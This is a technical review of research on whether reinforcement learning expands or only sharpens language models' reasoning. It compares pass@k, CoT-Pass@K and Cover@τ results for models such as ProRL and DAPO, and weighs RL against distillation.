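In the 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues label each question as kept if both models solve it, gained if only the trained model does, lost if only the starting model does, and never solved if neither does. Their tests cover mathematics, science, programming, logic, language and factual recall. They used the same temperature as Yue and colleagues but doubled the limit on each response to 32,768 tokens.

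Wu and colleagues' main test case is ProRL, a long RL run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They describe its recipe as GRPO with several added measures to keep the model exploring. One is a KL penalty on the model's distance from a reference model, which is periodically replaced with a more recent version so that the model can move further from its starting point. ProRL's developers argue that base models catch up only in specialised areas where they were already well trained, and that RL can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere. Four of the eight people who wrote the Wu paper also worked on ProRL, so the paper is partly a test of their own earlier claim.

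| RL-trained model | Attempts per question | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,048 or 8,192 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,048 or 8,192 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,048 or 8,192 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,048 or 8,192 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 1,024 or 4,096 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
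| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 1,024 or 4,096 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 256 | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B (mathematics with images) | 8,192 | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Where the table gives two budgets, the larger one applies to mathematics. Losses outnumber gains in every row. For ProRL-1.5B-v2 the ratio is about 3.6 to 1, but the starting model solved 2,563 questions and failed only 841, so it had more to lose than to gain. After training, the model failed 6.8% of the questions it had solved before and solved 5.7% of those it had failed, so the rates are much closer than the counts.

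Some of the changes are also luck, since a question that a model very rarely solves may enter the reachable set in one round of sampling and not in the next. Luck should produce about as many gains as losses. The Phi-4 model's 39 changed questions split 16 to 23, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. For OLMo, the equivalent figure is about one time in seven. The OVR counts are nearly even. The other five rows are hard to explain by chance, and ProRL's losses far exceed what chance would produce. These five are not fully independent, though, because the two ProRL models share a starting model, as do the two 7B models, and all five were tested on many of the same questions.

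Some of the ProRL losses were also in factual recall rather than reasoning. Of the 163 questions that version 1 lost, 26 came from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall on which it gained only three. Version 2 made 39 of its 48 gains outside mathematics.

The table can't show whether long training caused ProRL's losses, because ProRL is also smaller than most of the other models and learned from different data with a different recipe. AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B began from the same distilled model, yet on olympiad problems AceReason lost 6 and Skywork lost 31. Something about the recipe therefore matters, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify what. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, they measured the outcomes of complete recipes, and finding the cause would take runs that change one part at a time.

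Comparisons of released models can help someone choose between one of these RL-trained models and its starting model, because they show which solves more problems at a given budget. But all six starting models used for the table had already gone through some fine-tuning, so the counts are weak evidence of what RL would add to a purely pretrained model. Developers also presumably release the versions with the best first-attempt scores, which may not be the versions that can solve the most problems.

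### Where RL keeps its lead

The table leaves out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that formed part of ProRL's training data. Wu and colleagues report it separately, with budgets of up to 16,384 attempts, and it includes the best evidence for expansion. The table below shows selected tasks, with scores in percent:

| Task | Start, pass@1 | ProRL, pass@1 | Largest budget (k) | Start at that budget | ProRL at that budget |
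|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| arc_1d | 1 | 4 | 2,048 | 57 | 68 |
| boxnet | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| Leg counting | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |

In graph colouring, the model must give each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. On the hard version, RL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. This is a clear case of sharpening, and a useful one, because the trained model usually needs only one attempt.

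With 20 vertices, the starting model reached only 41% after 1,024 attempts, while ProRL had reached 100% after eight. Wu and colleagues count this as expansion because ProRL still led at 4,096 attempts. But the starting model's score was rising quickly, from 76% at 2,048 attempts to 90% at 4,096, so more attempts might well have moved this task into the same group as the hard version. The boxnet result is stronger evidence of expansion, because the starting model needed 16,384 attempts to match what ProRL achieved with about 512, and its score was rising slowly. The arc_1d task, which involves finding the rule that transforms a row of digits, also showed a lasting lead, though only up to 2,048 attempts.

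Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that RL may have helped with these tasks by making the model better at combining steps it could already do separately. They also suggest that RL may simply have taught the model to write answers in a form the checker accepts. The starting model's boxnet answers often wrapped the required list in extra text or brackets. The researchers rewrote prompts and cleaned up such answers before checking them, and some of the corrections applied only to the starting model. ProRL still led on the three tasks after these changes, but any formatting errors the cleaning missed would make its lead look larger than it is.

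The result was the opposite on leg counting, where the model gets a list of animals and must work out their total number of legs. ProRL did much better than the starting model on one attempt. It solved 30% of the questions within two attempts but no more within 1,024, by which point the starting model had solved 40%.

### Likely text and reachable solutions

Pass@k shows whether a model reaches an answer but not whether RL changed the reasoning that leads there. To study the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues measured how surprising the RL-trained model's responses were to the base model. Their measure, perplexity, is

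perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. It equals 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 2 if the tokens have a typical probability of one half.

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and collected 16 responses to each from the 7B base model and 16 from its RL-trained version. The RL-trained version's responses had perplexities under the base model that fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resembled text the base model tends to write. Yue and colleagues concluded that all the RL-trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model's distribution.

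That conclusion goes too far. Perplexity is an average per token, and small uncertainties multiply over a long response. At a perplexity of 1.2, a 1,000-token response has a probability of 1.2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁹, so the base model would almost certainly never produce that exact response. The same is true of its own samples, so the low probability doesn't show that the RL-trained model found anything new either. The test can show that the RL-trained model's responses resemble the base model's, but not whether the base model can reach a solution.

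Averaging over tokens can also hide a crucial step. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 999 of them a probability of 0.9 each but gives the other, where the solution takes an unusual turn, a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is then about 1.13, compared with 1.11 if that token were as likely as the others. Judged by its perplexity, the solution would look ordinary, although the base model would take that turn only about once in a million tries. Yue and colleagues also used only two problems, and they did not choose them as cases where RL had succeeded and the base model had failed.

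Wu and colleagues came closer to those cases by measuring how likely ProRL and its starting model found reasoning traces written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions that the starting model solved but ProRL did not, the traces became less likely after RL. For Sonnet 4's traces on AIME 2024, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12. On olympiad questions that only ProRL solved, the traces became more likely, with perplexity falling from 1.65 to 1.38 for Sonnet 4 and from 1.41 to 1.28 for R1.

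This links the gains and losses to changes in the model's probabilities, so they are less likely to be due to sampling chance. The evidence on gains is limited, however, because neither version of ProRL gained more than nine mathematics questions in total. Style may also explain some of the increases. RL shortened the model's average response from about 10,400 tokens to 6,500, and a model trained to write shorter responses may assign lower probability to another model's long traces even when it could solve the problem its own way.

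### More varied wording, fewer different answers

Wu and colleagues found that a model's token choices can become more varied while its final answers become less varied. So if RL-trained models stop solving some problems because their samples become too alike, keeping token choices varied may not fix this. The study sampled 32 responses per question on five mathematics benchmarks and calculated entropy, −Σ p log p, in two ways. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over each response. Answer entropy measures how evenly the 32 final answers are spread over different values, and is 0 if all the answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two.

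| Starting model and RL-trained model | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → ProRL | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B → AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |

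ProRL and DAPO-32B became less certain about individual tokens but gave fewer distinct final answers. This can happen because a model can word the same argument in many ways or reach the same answer by different methods. The two 7B models also show a mismatch, since Skywork is more certain than AceReason about its next token but its final answers vary slightly more.

A developer who tracks only token entropy could therefore think a model is still exploring when nearly all its attempts give the same answer. Lower answer entropy can also be a result of improvement, since most of these questions have one correct answer and a better model will give it more often. It is harmful on questions where the model settles on a wrong answer, but an average over the whole benchmark mixes those with questions where it settles on the right one.

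## What pass@k can and cannot show

Pass@k comparisons treat one accepted answer among k attempts as evidence that a model can solve a problem. That evidence is weaker if the answer was a lucky guess, if chance decided which problems counted as solvable, or if the test settings favored one model. Even with a perfect test, researchers would disagree about whether one success in a thousand attempts counts as an ability.

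### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would be right about once in a thousand tries, which gives a pass@k of about 23% at k = 256, 64% at k = 1,024 and nearly 100% at k = 8,192. In tests by Wu and colleagues, ProRL solved 83.3% of AIME 2024 within 8,192 attempts and its starting model solved 93.3%. Both did worse than random guessing would because they keep returning to the same wrong answers.

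Lucky guesses probably also help the starting model more than the RL-trained one, because RL makes final answers less varied. On a problem that neither model can solve, a model that guesses 200 different answers is more likely to hit the right number than one that keeps repeating the same five.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Beyond Pass@k*. They tested an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on a set of probability questions that had only 30 different answers among them. Given 8,192 attempts at each question, the model got every question right at least once. They conclude that pass@k at large k does not separate ability from chance when there are few possible answers.

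Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. For AIME 2024, they asked the 7B base model for answers without any working and dropped problems that it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. That left 18 of the 30 problems, on which the pass@k curves looked much as before. They then read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%, and counted how many had at least one solution with valid reasoning:

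| Test | Starting model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The starting model had solved a seventh AIME problem, but its solution skipped steps and the researchers left it out. These checks count against the idea that the base model's rare successes are mostly luck. But the checks are very small, especially on the hard problems where guessing matters most. A result of 5 out of 6 is compatible with a true share from 36% to almost 100%.

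The result also depends on how strict the grader is. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning by the base model. In one of them, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, and the model reaches the correct answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict grader would reject the solution because of the arithmetic.

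Guessing is unlikely to explain why the curves cross in programming, where a program must pass every unit test. But no checker is perfect, and Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false acceptances matter when a model makes many attempts. If a checker accepts one in 10,000 wrong responses, a problem the model can't solve has a 56% chance of counting as solved after 8,192 attempts.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

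*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a metric called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response as correct only if both its final answer and its chain of thought (the written working) are correct. Another language model judges the working, because people can't read a thousand solutions to every problem. The calculation is otherwise the same as for pass@k. If 10 of 1,024 responses have the right answer but none has valid working, pass@1024 is 1 and CoT-Pass@1024 is 0.

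The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues instructed it to go through each solution step by step, list any errors or omissions, and finish with yes or no. They ran it three times on each response and plotted the results under three rules for accepting a response, which required at least one yes, at least two, or all three.

They compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On plain pass@K, the base model caught up with DAPO and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, DAPO stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. One AIME problem, about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, shows how the two metrics can differ. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square but still got the correct answer, 480.

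DAPO differed little from its base model on MATH500 and AMC 2023, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions unlike DAPO's training problems. Wen and colleagues also compared Skywork's mathematics model with the distilled model it started from, and found no clear gap on AIME at large K, even when they checked the reasoning. Their results therefore support the claim that reinforcement learning expanded what one base model could solve on two sets of 30 problems, but give much weaker support for models that have already learned from a teacher.

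Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) initially called pass@K a flawed measure of reasoning. In the 2026 version of their paper, they limit this criticism to mathematics with easily guessed answers and accept pass@K for programming. They found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model up to 1,024 attempts on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Wu and colleagues tested the same two models with 2,048 attempts and found almost no difference on version 6 (63.4% for AceReason and 64.1% for its starting model). AceReason's lead may have vanished with more attempts, or the two groups may have tested the models under different conditions.

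The main weakness of CoT-Pass@K is the judge model. Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each solution because, as they acknowledge, it makes mistakes and is sometimes inconsistent. Suppose it accepts a flawed solution 10% of the time. If its three verdicts were independent, requiring all three to be positive would cut this rate to 0.1%, while requiring only one would raise it to 27%. If ten solutions to a problem reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, the chance that at least one is accepted would be about 1% under the strict rule and 96% under the lenient one. But the same model gives all three verdicts, so its errors are likely to recur, and the strict rule probably helps less than it would if the verdicts were independent.

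The judge may also treat the two models differently. Wu and colleagues found that DAPO-32B's responses averaged 4,989 tokens, compared with 1,426 for its base model. The judge's instructions count missing steps as errors, so it may reject short solutions that are valid but skip steps. Longer solutions have more room for mistakes, so the bias could favor either model. Wen and colleagues read cases where the judge had rejected every solution with a correct answer, and agreed that the critical errors it found were real. But reading rejected solutions doesn't show how many flawed ones the judge accepted. A blind comparison with human markers, on solutions from both models, would be a better test of bias.

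Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only correct answers could improve reasoning. They assume that valid reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 10% of a model's responses use valid reasoning and 90% of those reach the correct answer, while 10% of the flawed responses do. The overall success rate is then 18%. With large groups of rollouts, GRPO gives valid responses an average advantage of about +1.9 and flawed ones about −0.2, so training makes valid reasoning more common.

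But this is only an average, and a response with flawed reasoning still gets a positive advantage if it reaches the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model reached almost 100% accuracy on many training problems. On those problems, the judge typically accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers. Once every rollout reaches the right answer, GRPO's advantages are zero, so training on that reward can no longer remove the remaining errors in reasoning. The argument also requires the model to sample some valid solutions during training, so it doesn't explain how RL could help the model solve a problem for which it never samples one.

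### Problems at the edge of the budget

If a model fails all n attempts at a problem, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The limit falls from about 1.2% after 256 failures to 0.3% after 1,024 and 0.04% after 8,192.

The table shows how often a problem would appear to move in or out of reach by chance, if the models before and after training had exactly the same success rate:

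| Success rate of both models | Chance that only one solves it in 256 attempts | Chance that only one solves it in 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 0.0001 | 5% | 49% |
| 0.001 | 35% | 0.06% |
| 0.01 | 14% | practically 0 |

With more attempts, a model will reliably solve problems with success rates around 0.001 at least once, but whether it solves some harder ones will then depend on chance. To estimate how many results differ by chance, researchers could sample the starting model twice and count the problems it solves in only one of the two rounds.

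Publishing the success count for each problem would help even more. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) estimated each problem's success rate p from 128 responses and predicted whole pass@k curves with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. The mean squared error was below 0.0001, as expected if the attempts are independent. The curve therefore adds almost nothing to the individual success rates. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* also points out that a fall in pass@256 can hide newly solved problems.

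### Sampling settings, prompts and length limits

A success rate depends on the sampler as well as the model. At temperature 0.6, a token that was 100 times less likely than the model's top choice becomes about 2,150 times less likely. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used this temperature and also discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held roughly 5% of the probability. Both settings make a solution harder to find if it begins with an unusual step.

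When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature to match the base model's token entropy, the RL-trained model still had a lower pass@k at large k. On AMC 2023, the higher temperature roughly doubled its token entropy, from 0.22 to about 0.47. But equal token entropy doesn't guarantee equally varied final answers, as DAPO-32B's results show.

Yue and colleagues also tried a range of temperatures. The base model got worse above 1.0 as its text became less coherent, while the RL-trained model changed little. They chose 0.6 because both models performed well there. The fairest comparison would use the best temperature for each model at each value of k, chosen on separate problems.

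Prompts and answer formats mostly disadvantage the starting model, so they are unlikely to explain why base models did better at large k. They are a more serious concern when the RL-trained model is ahead. On the Reasoning Gym puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that the starting model often wrote repeated prime factors as powers, or put spaces between the letters of a palindrome. The checker would have rejected these answers if the researchers had not converted them first.

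Limits on response length vary widely between studies, from 32,768 tokens in the tests by Wu and colleagues to 1,024 on MATH500 and AMC 2023 and 2,048 on AIME in *Flat-RLVR* (2026). DAPO-32B's average response exceeds both *Flat-RLVR* limits. A tight limit favours models that write shorter responses. RL made DAPO-32B's responses longer and ProRL's shorter, so the same limit could hurt one RL-trained model and help another.

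### Problems the model may have seen before

With enough attempts, a base model may also solve a problem by recalling a solution from its pretraining data that it could not have worked out itself. Wen and colleagues suggest this as one reason the base model did so well on MATH500 and AMC 2023, but they can't test it without knowing what Qwen was trained on. The problems may instead have been easy enough for the base model to work out.

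AIME 2025 is better evidence because it appeared after the base model's training data ended. DAPO's lead in valid solutions was larger on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which fits the idea that memorised solutions had helped the base model on the earlier test. But two sets of 30 problems can differ in other ways. Dragoi and colleagues use computer-generated questions, which are much less likely to appear in the training data.

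### When does better reliability become a new ability?

Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10. Whether the model has gained a new ability depends on whether "ability" means solving the problem reliably or solving it at all.

The case for reliability starts with its practical value to users. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a user needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of getting a correct solution, and some way to recognise it. Unit tests may identify a correct program, but for most mathematics problems the user has no answer key, and the most common answer among the attempts will probably be wrong. If the chance is 9 in 10, one attempt is usually enough.

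Small differences in reliability also compound over longer tasks. If a task consists of ten such problems and the model can't check its work between them, its chance of completing them all rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 35%. A gain that counts only as sharpening on each part can therefore make the whole task feasible.

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, which makes reliability explicit by measuring the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have 50% accuracy. But the first model's Cover@τ falls from 100% at τ = 0.2 to 0% at τ = 0.8, while the second's is 50% at both. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) had already introduced a similar metric, G-Pass@k, which requires a chosen share of k responses to be correct.

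Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. For a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k equals the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from τ = 0 to τ = p. Averaging over the problems gives

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, from 0 to 1

Every τ has equal weight at k = 1, but at k = 256, 95% of the weight falls on values of τ below 1.2%, so pass@256 is a poor measure of how reliably a model solves problems. A threshold of 5% would also exclude random guessing on both AIME and the questions with 30 possible answers.

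Dragoi and colleagues trained a 7B instruction-tuned Qwen model with several RL algorithms and tested it on five kinds of generated mathematics questions that differed from the training questions. GSPO is a version of GRPO that works with the probabilities of whole responses, and KL-Cov adds a penalty on selected tokens to preserve exploration. Scores are percentages:

| Training | Accuracy | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
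|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

The starting model solved almost nothing reliably. The models trained with GRPO and GSPO had nearly the same accuracy, but the GRPO model solved more problems at the lower threshold and the GSPO model solved more at the higher one. On the test's probability questions, the starting model was well ahead at large k but lost most of that coverage once the threshold rose to 2.5%. By this standard, RL added a great deal, though the result doesn't show whether RL found any solutions the starting model couldn't.

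The argument for measuring reachability is that it helps show what RL can learn and where the solutions come from. As *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) argues, a high pass@k shows that the model can sample correct solutions for RL to reinforce. A run with few rollouts may still miss the rare ones. Yue and colleagues also use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, and say they are not measuring its practical usefulness. If the starting model already solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, pretraining or earlier fine-tuning has supplied most of what it needs, so crediting RL with discovering the solution would be misleading.

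Agents are models that act through tools over several steps, so whether they can reach a solution depends on the number of interaction rounds allowed in each attempt as well as the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines PASS@(k,T), where k is the number of attempts and T is the maximum number of rounds in each. Ordinary pass@k is the case T = 0. The number of rounds matters because an agent may need to look up one fact before it knows what to look up next, and many separate attempts without tools are a poor substitute for that.

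Pass@k is a reasonable way to measure whether a model can reach a solution, if researchers also control for guessing and state the sampling budget, but a poor way to measure how reliably it does so. Raising the success rate per sample from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10 is a large practical gain, but weak evidence that RL produced a new method. Raising it from 1 in 10 billion to 9 in 10 would count as a new ability by either standard, since no practical amount of sampling would have found the solution before training.

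## When distillation brings new problems within reach

The claim that distillation can do what RL cannot started with one comparison by Yue and colleagues. They plotted pass@k for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from R1, and for its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also plotted Oat-Zero, an RL-trained version of the same base model, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that it had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher and could therefore go beyond the base model's limits.

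The gap is large, but the two trained models differ in much more than the training method. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Oat-Zero trained on the harder part of a set of 7,500 competition problems, and the 7B version probably trained on similar problems. The distilled model trained on 800,000 worked responses from a much larger and stronger model, and these covered a much wider range of material. If Oat-Zero had trained on a hundred times as many problems, its curve might have looked different too.

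Pass@k also counts a long attempt the same as a short one. Wu and colleagues found that this distilled model averaged about 7,700 tokens per response on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 1,400 for the untuned Qwen2.5-32B. If the 7B base model's responses are about as short as the 32B model's, each attempt by the distilled model is roughly five times as long. Some of its lead at a given k may come from having more room to try things and correct mistakes within a single attempt.

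### The same problems, with and without solutions

A fairer test would start both methods from the same model and train them on the same problems. Wu and colleagues come closest to this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with the RL algorithm DAPO. They then drew 256 responses per question on six benchmarks. All scores are percentages:

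| Benchmark (questions) | SFT, pass@1 | DAPO, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | SFT, pass@256 | DAPO, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 60.0 | 62.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH500 (500) | 78.2 | 85.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva (272) | 36.0 | 40.8 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 |
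| Olympiad (675) | not given | not given | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

On Minerva, DAPO did better than the SFT model with one attempt but much worse with 256. Between 8 and 256 attempts, DAPO's score rose by 4 points and the SFT model's by 19. On AMC 2023 and MATH500, too, DAPO matched or beat the SFT model with up to 8 attempts and trailed it from 16 onwards.

The two AIME sets fit this pattern less well. On AIME 2025, DAPO gained two problems and lost none, so RL also widened the reachable set. SFT widened it more, gaining five problems and losing one. On AIME 2024, the SFT model gained four problems and lost four, and DAPO ended with one more reachable problem than the SFT model.

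Across the six benchmarks, SFT brought 101 questions within reach and lost 50. DAPO gained 45 and lost 110 on five of them, and had a net gain of one question on the sixth, AIME 2024. SFT's gains on MATH500 and Olympiad are too lopsided to put down to chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven would turn up less than one time in a hundred on each benchmark. The Minerva result is less clear, because SFT gained 28 questions and lost 18, and a split at least that uneven would turn up nearly one time in five. DAPO lost 34 questions on Minerva and gained 12, which is much harder to put down to chance.

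Whether this is a test of distillation depends on who wrote the solutions, which Wu and colleagues don't say. In *DeepMath-103K*, the paper that describes the data set, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) say they attached three solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to each problem, for uses such as SFT. We can infer that the SFT run was probably distillation from R1.

The SFT model's score on AIME 2024 is slightly at odds with this. It solved 20% of the problems on the first attempt, whereas DeepSeek's own distilled model, which started from the same Qwen checkpoint, averages 53%. If both learned from R1, the SFT model learned much less. Its training run may have been short, or Wu and colleagues may have used only some of the solutions.

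The DAPO run may also understate what RL can do. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on their own data with RL, and report first-attempt gains of 23.0 points on AIME 2024 and 19.1 on AIME 2025. Those gains alone are larger than the DAPO scores in the table. The table's first-attempt scores all correspond to whole numbers of questions, which suggests that each is based on one response per question. With 30 questions, the difference could be noise. But the comparison covers only one SFT run and one RL run, and a better-tuned RL run could have had a higher or lower pass@256.

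Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation for the SFT gains. He and colleagues searched their raw data for problems from common benchmarks and found 90% of AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, 77% of MATH500, and about a third of Minerva and Olympiad. They removed these problems, along with paraphrases that a language model identified. A student trained on the cleaned set could therefore not have learned many test solutions from it, although the base model's pretraining data may have included some of them.

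### Reasoning style or new knowledge?

Suppose the SFT gain is real and came from R1. A teacher's solution shows the student how to work on a problem, including when to check a step and when to give up on an approach and try another. It may also contain mathematics that the student didn't know. To find out which of these widens the reachable set, Kim and colleagues trained a student that was meant to learn the way of working without the new mathematics.

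Kim and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and sampled 256 responses to each of the 7,500 questions in the MATH training set. They discarded every question that the model failed all 256 times. For each remaining question, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, wrote eight solutions, and they fine-tuned the student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on up to four correct ones. Since the student could already solve each of these questions at least occasionally, they reasoned that the teacher's solutions would give it no new knowledge. They call the fine-tuned student the reasoning-only model.

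The teacher, QwQ-32B, solved 76.7% of AIME 2025 within 64 attempts, while the student's base model solved 56.7% within 256, so the student could have learned to solve many more problems. The reasoning-only model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%. On AIME 2025, it beat the base model when both had few attempts, but the base model caught up and overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and got the same result.

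By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had the same base model and DeepSeek's full 800,000 samples, reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on AIME 2025. The base model reached only 56.7% with 512 attempts. On MATH500, the distilled model improved substantially at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model had rarely or never solved, where the reasoning-only model gained little.

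Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it introduces new knowledge, and that learning reasoning patterns alone has the same effect as RL. The first half of this does not follow from their experiment, because the two students differ in almost everything:

| | Reasoning-only model | DeepSeek's distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
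| Training responses | At most about 29,000 | 800,000 |
| Problems | Competition problems the base model had solved | A much wider range |
| Accuracy on MATH500 | 68% | 85%, as measured by Wu and colleagues |

The accuracy row matters most here, because a student that reaches 68% has learned much less of its teacher's way of working than one that reaches 85%. Perhaps reasoning style does bring new problems within reach, but only after training on far more than 29,000 examples. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a lack of knowledge.

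The filter also changed the training set very little. The base model had solved 97.2% of the 7,500 MATH training questions within 256 attempts, so only about 210 were discarded. One could test the role of knowledge by training a second student on the same number of QwQ solutions, all to problems that the base model always fails, and comparing the two students. MATH is too easy for this test, since 210 problems are too few for a training set.

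The reasoning-only model probably did learn some new mathematics. A model may solve a geometry problem once in 256 attempts by working through coordinates, while the teacher's solution uses a theorem that the student has never applied. Training on that solution could teach the student the theorem, even though the problem was already within reach. If so, the negative result is more interesting, because the student learned new mathematics and still couldn't solve any new problems.

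The AIME gain from 56.7% to 70.0% is only four problems out of 30. Kim and colleagues also sampled the two models differently, with a temperature of 0.9 and a bare question for the base model, and a temperature of 0.6 and DeepSeek's recommended prompt for the distilled one. The AIME result alone therefore can't establish that the gain is real, but it probably is, because the MATH500 results and the curves from Yue and colleagues also show gains from distillation.

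The evidence still supports a narrower finding, that SFT on a strong teacher's solutions doesn't always widen the set of problems within a model's reach. The DeepMath experiment is consistent with this. Its problems were mostly harder than those in MATH and included university subjects such as abstract algebra and differential equations, and SFT did bring new questions within reach. That could be due to new knowledge or simply to the greater number and difficulty of the problems.

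### How much a few hundred traces can do

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, varied the amount of teacher data directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on between 100 and 20,000 correct R1 traces and tested the results on AIME 2024. They sorted its 30 questions into four tiers according to how well existing models did on them: 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard. Each model made eight attempts per question, with one exception that the table notes. The last row is OpenThinker2-32B, a public model that other developers had trained from the same starting point on about a million traces. All scores are percentages:

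| R1 traces | Accuracy, all questions | Solved at least once | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 33 | 14 | 1 |
| 100 | 8 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| 200 | 31 | 53 | 59 | 3 |
| 500 | 45 | 63 | 83 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 87 (in 32 attempts) | 93 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 83 | 93 | 39 |
| 5,000 | 63 | 77 | 91 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 83 | 98 | 52 |
| 20,000 | 64 | 80 | 94 | 49 |
| About 1,000,000 | 72 | 87 | 98 | 65 |

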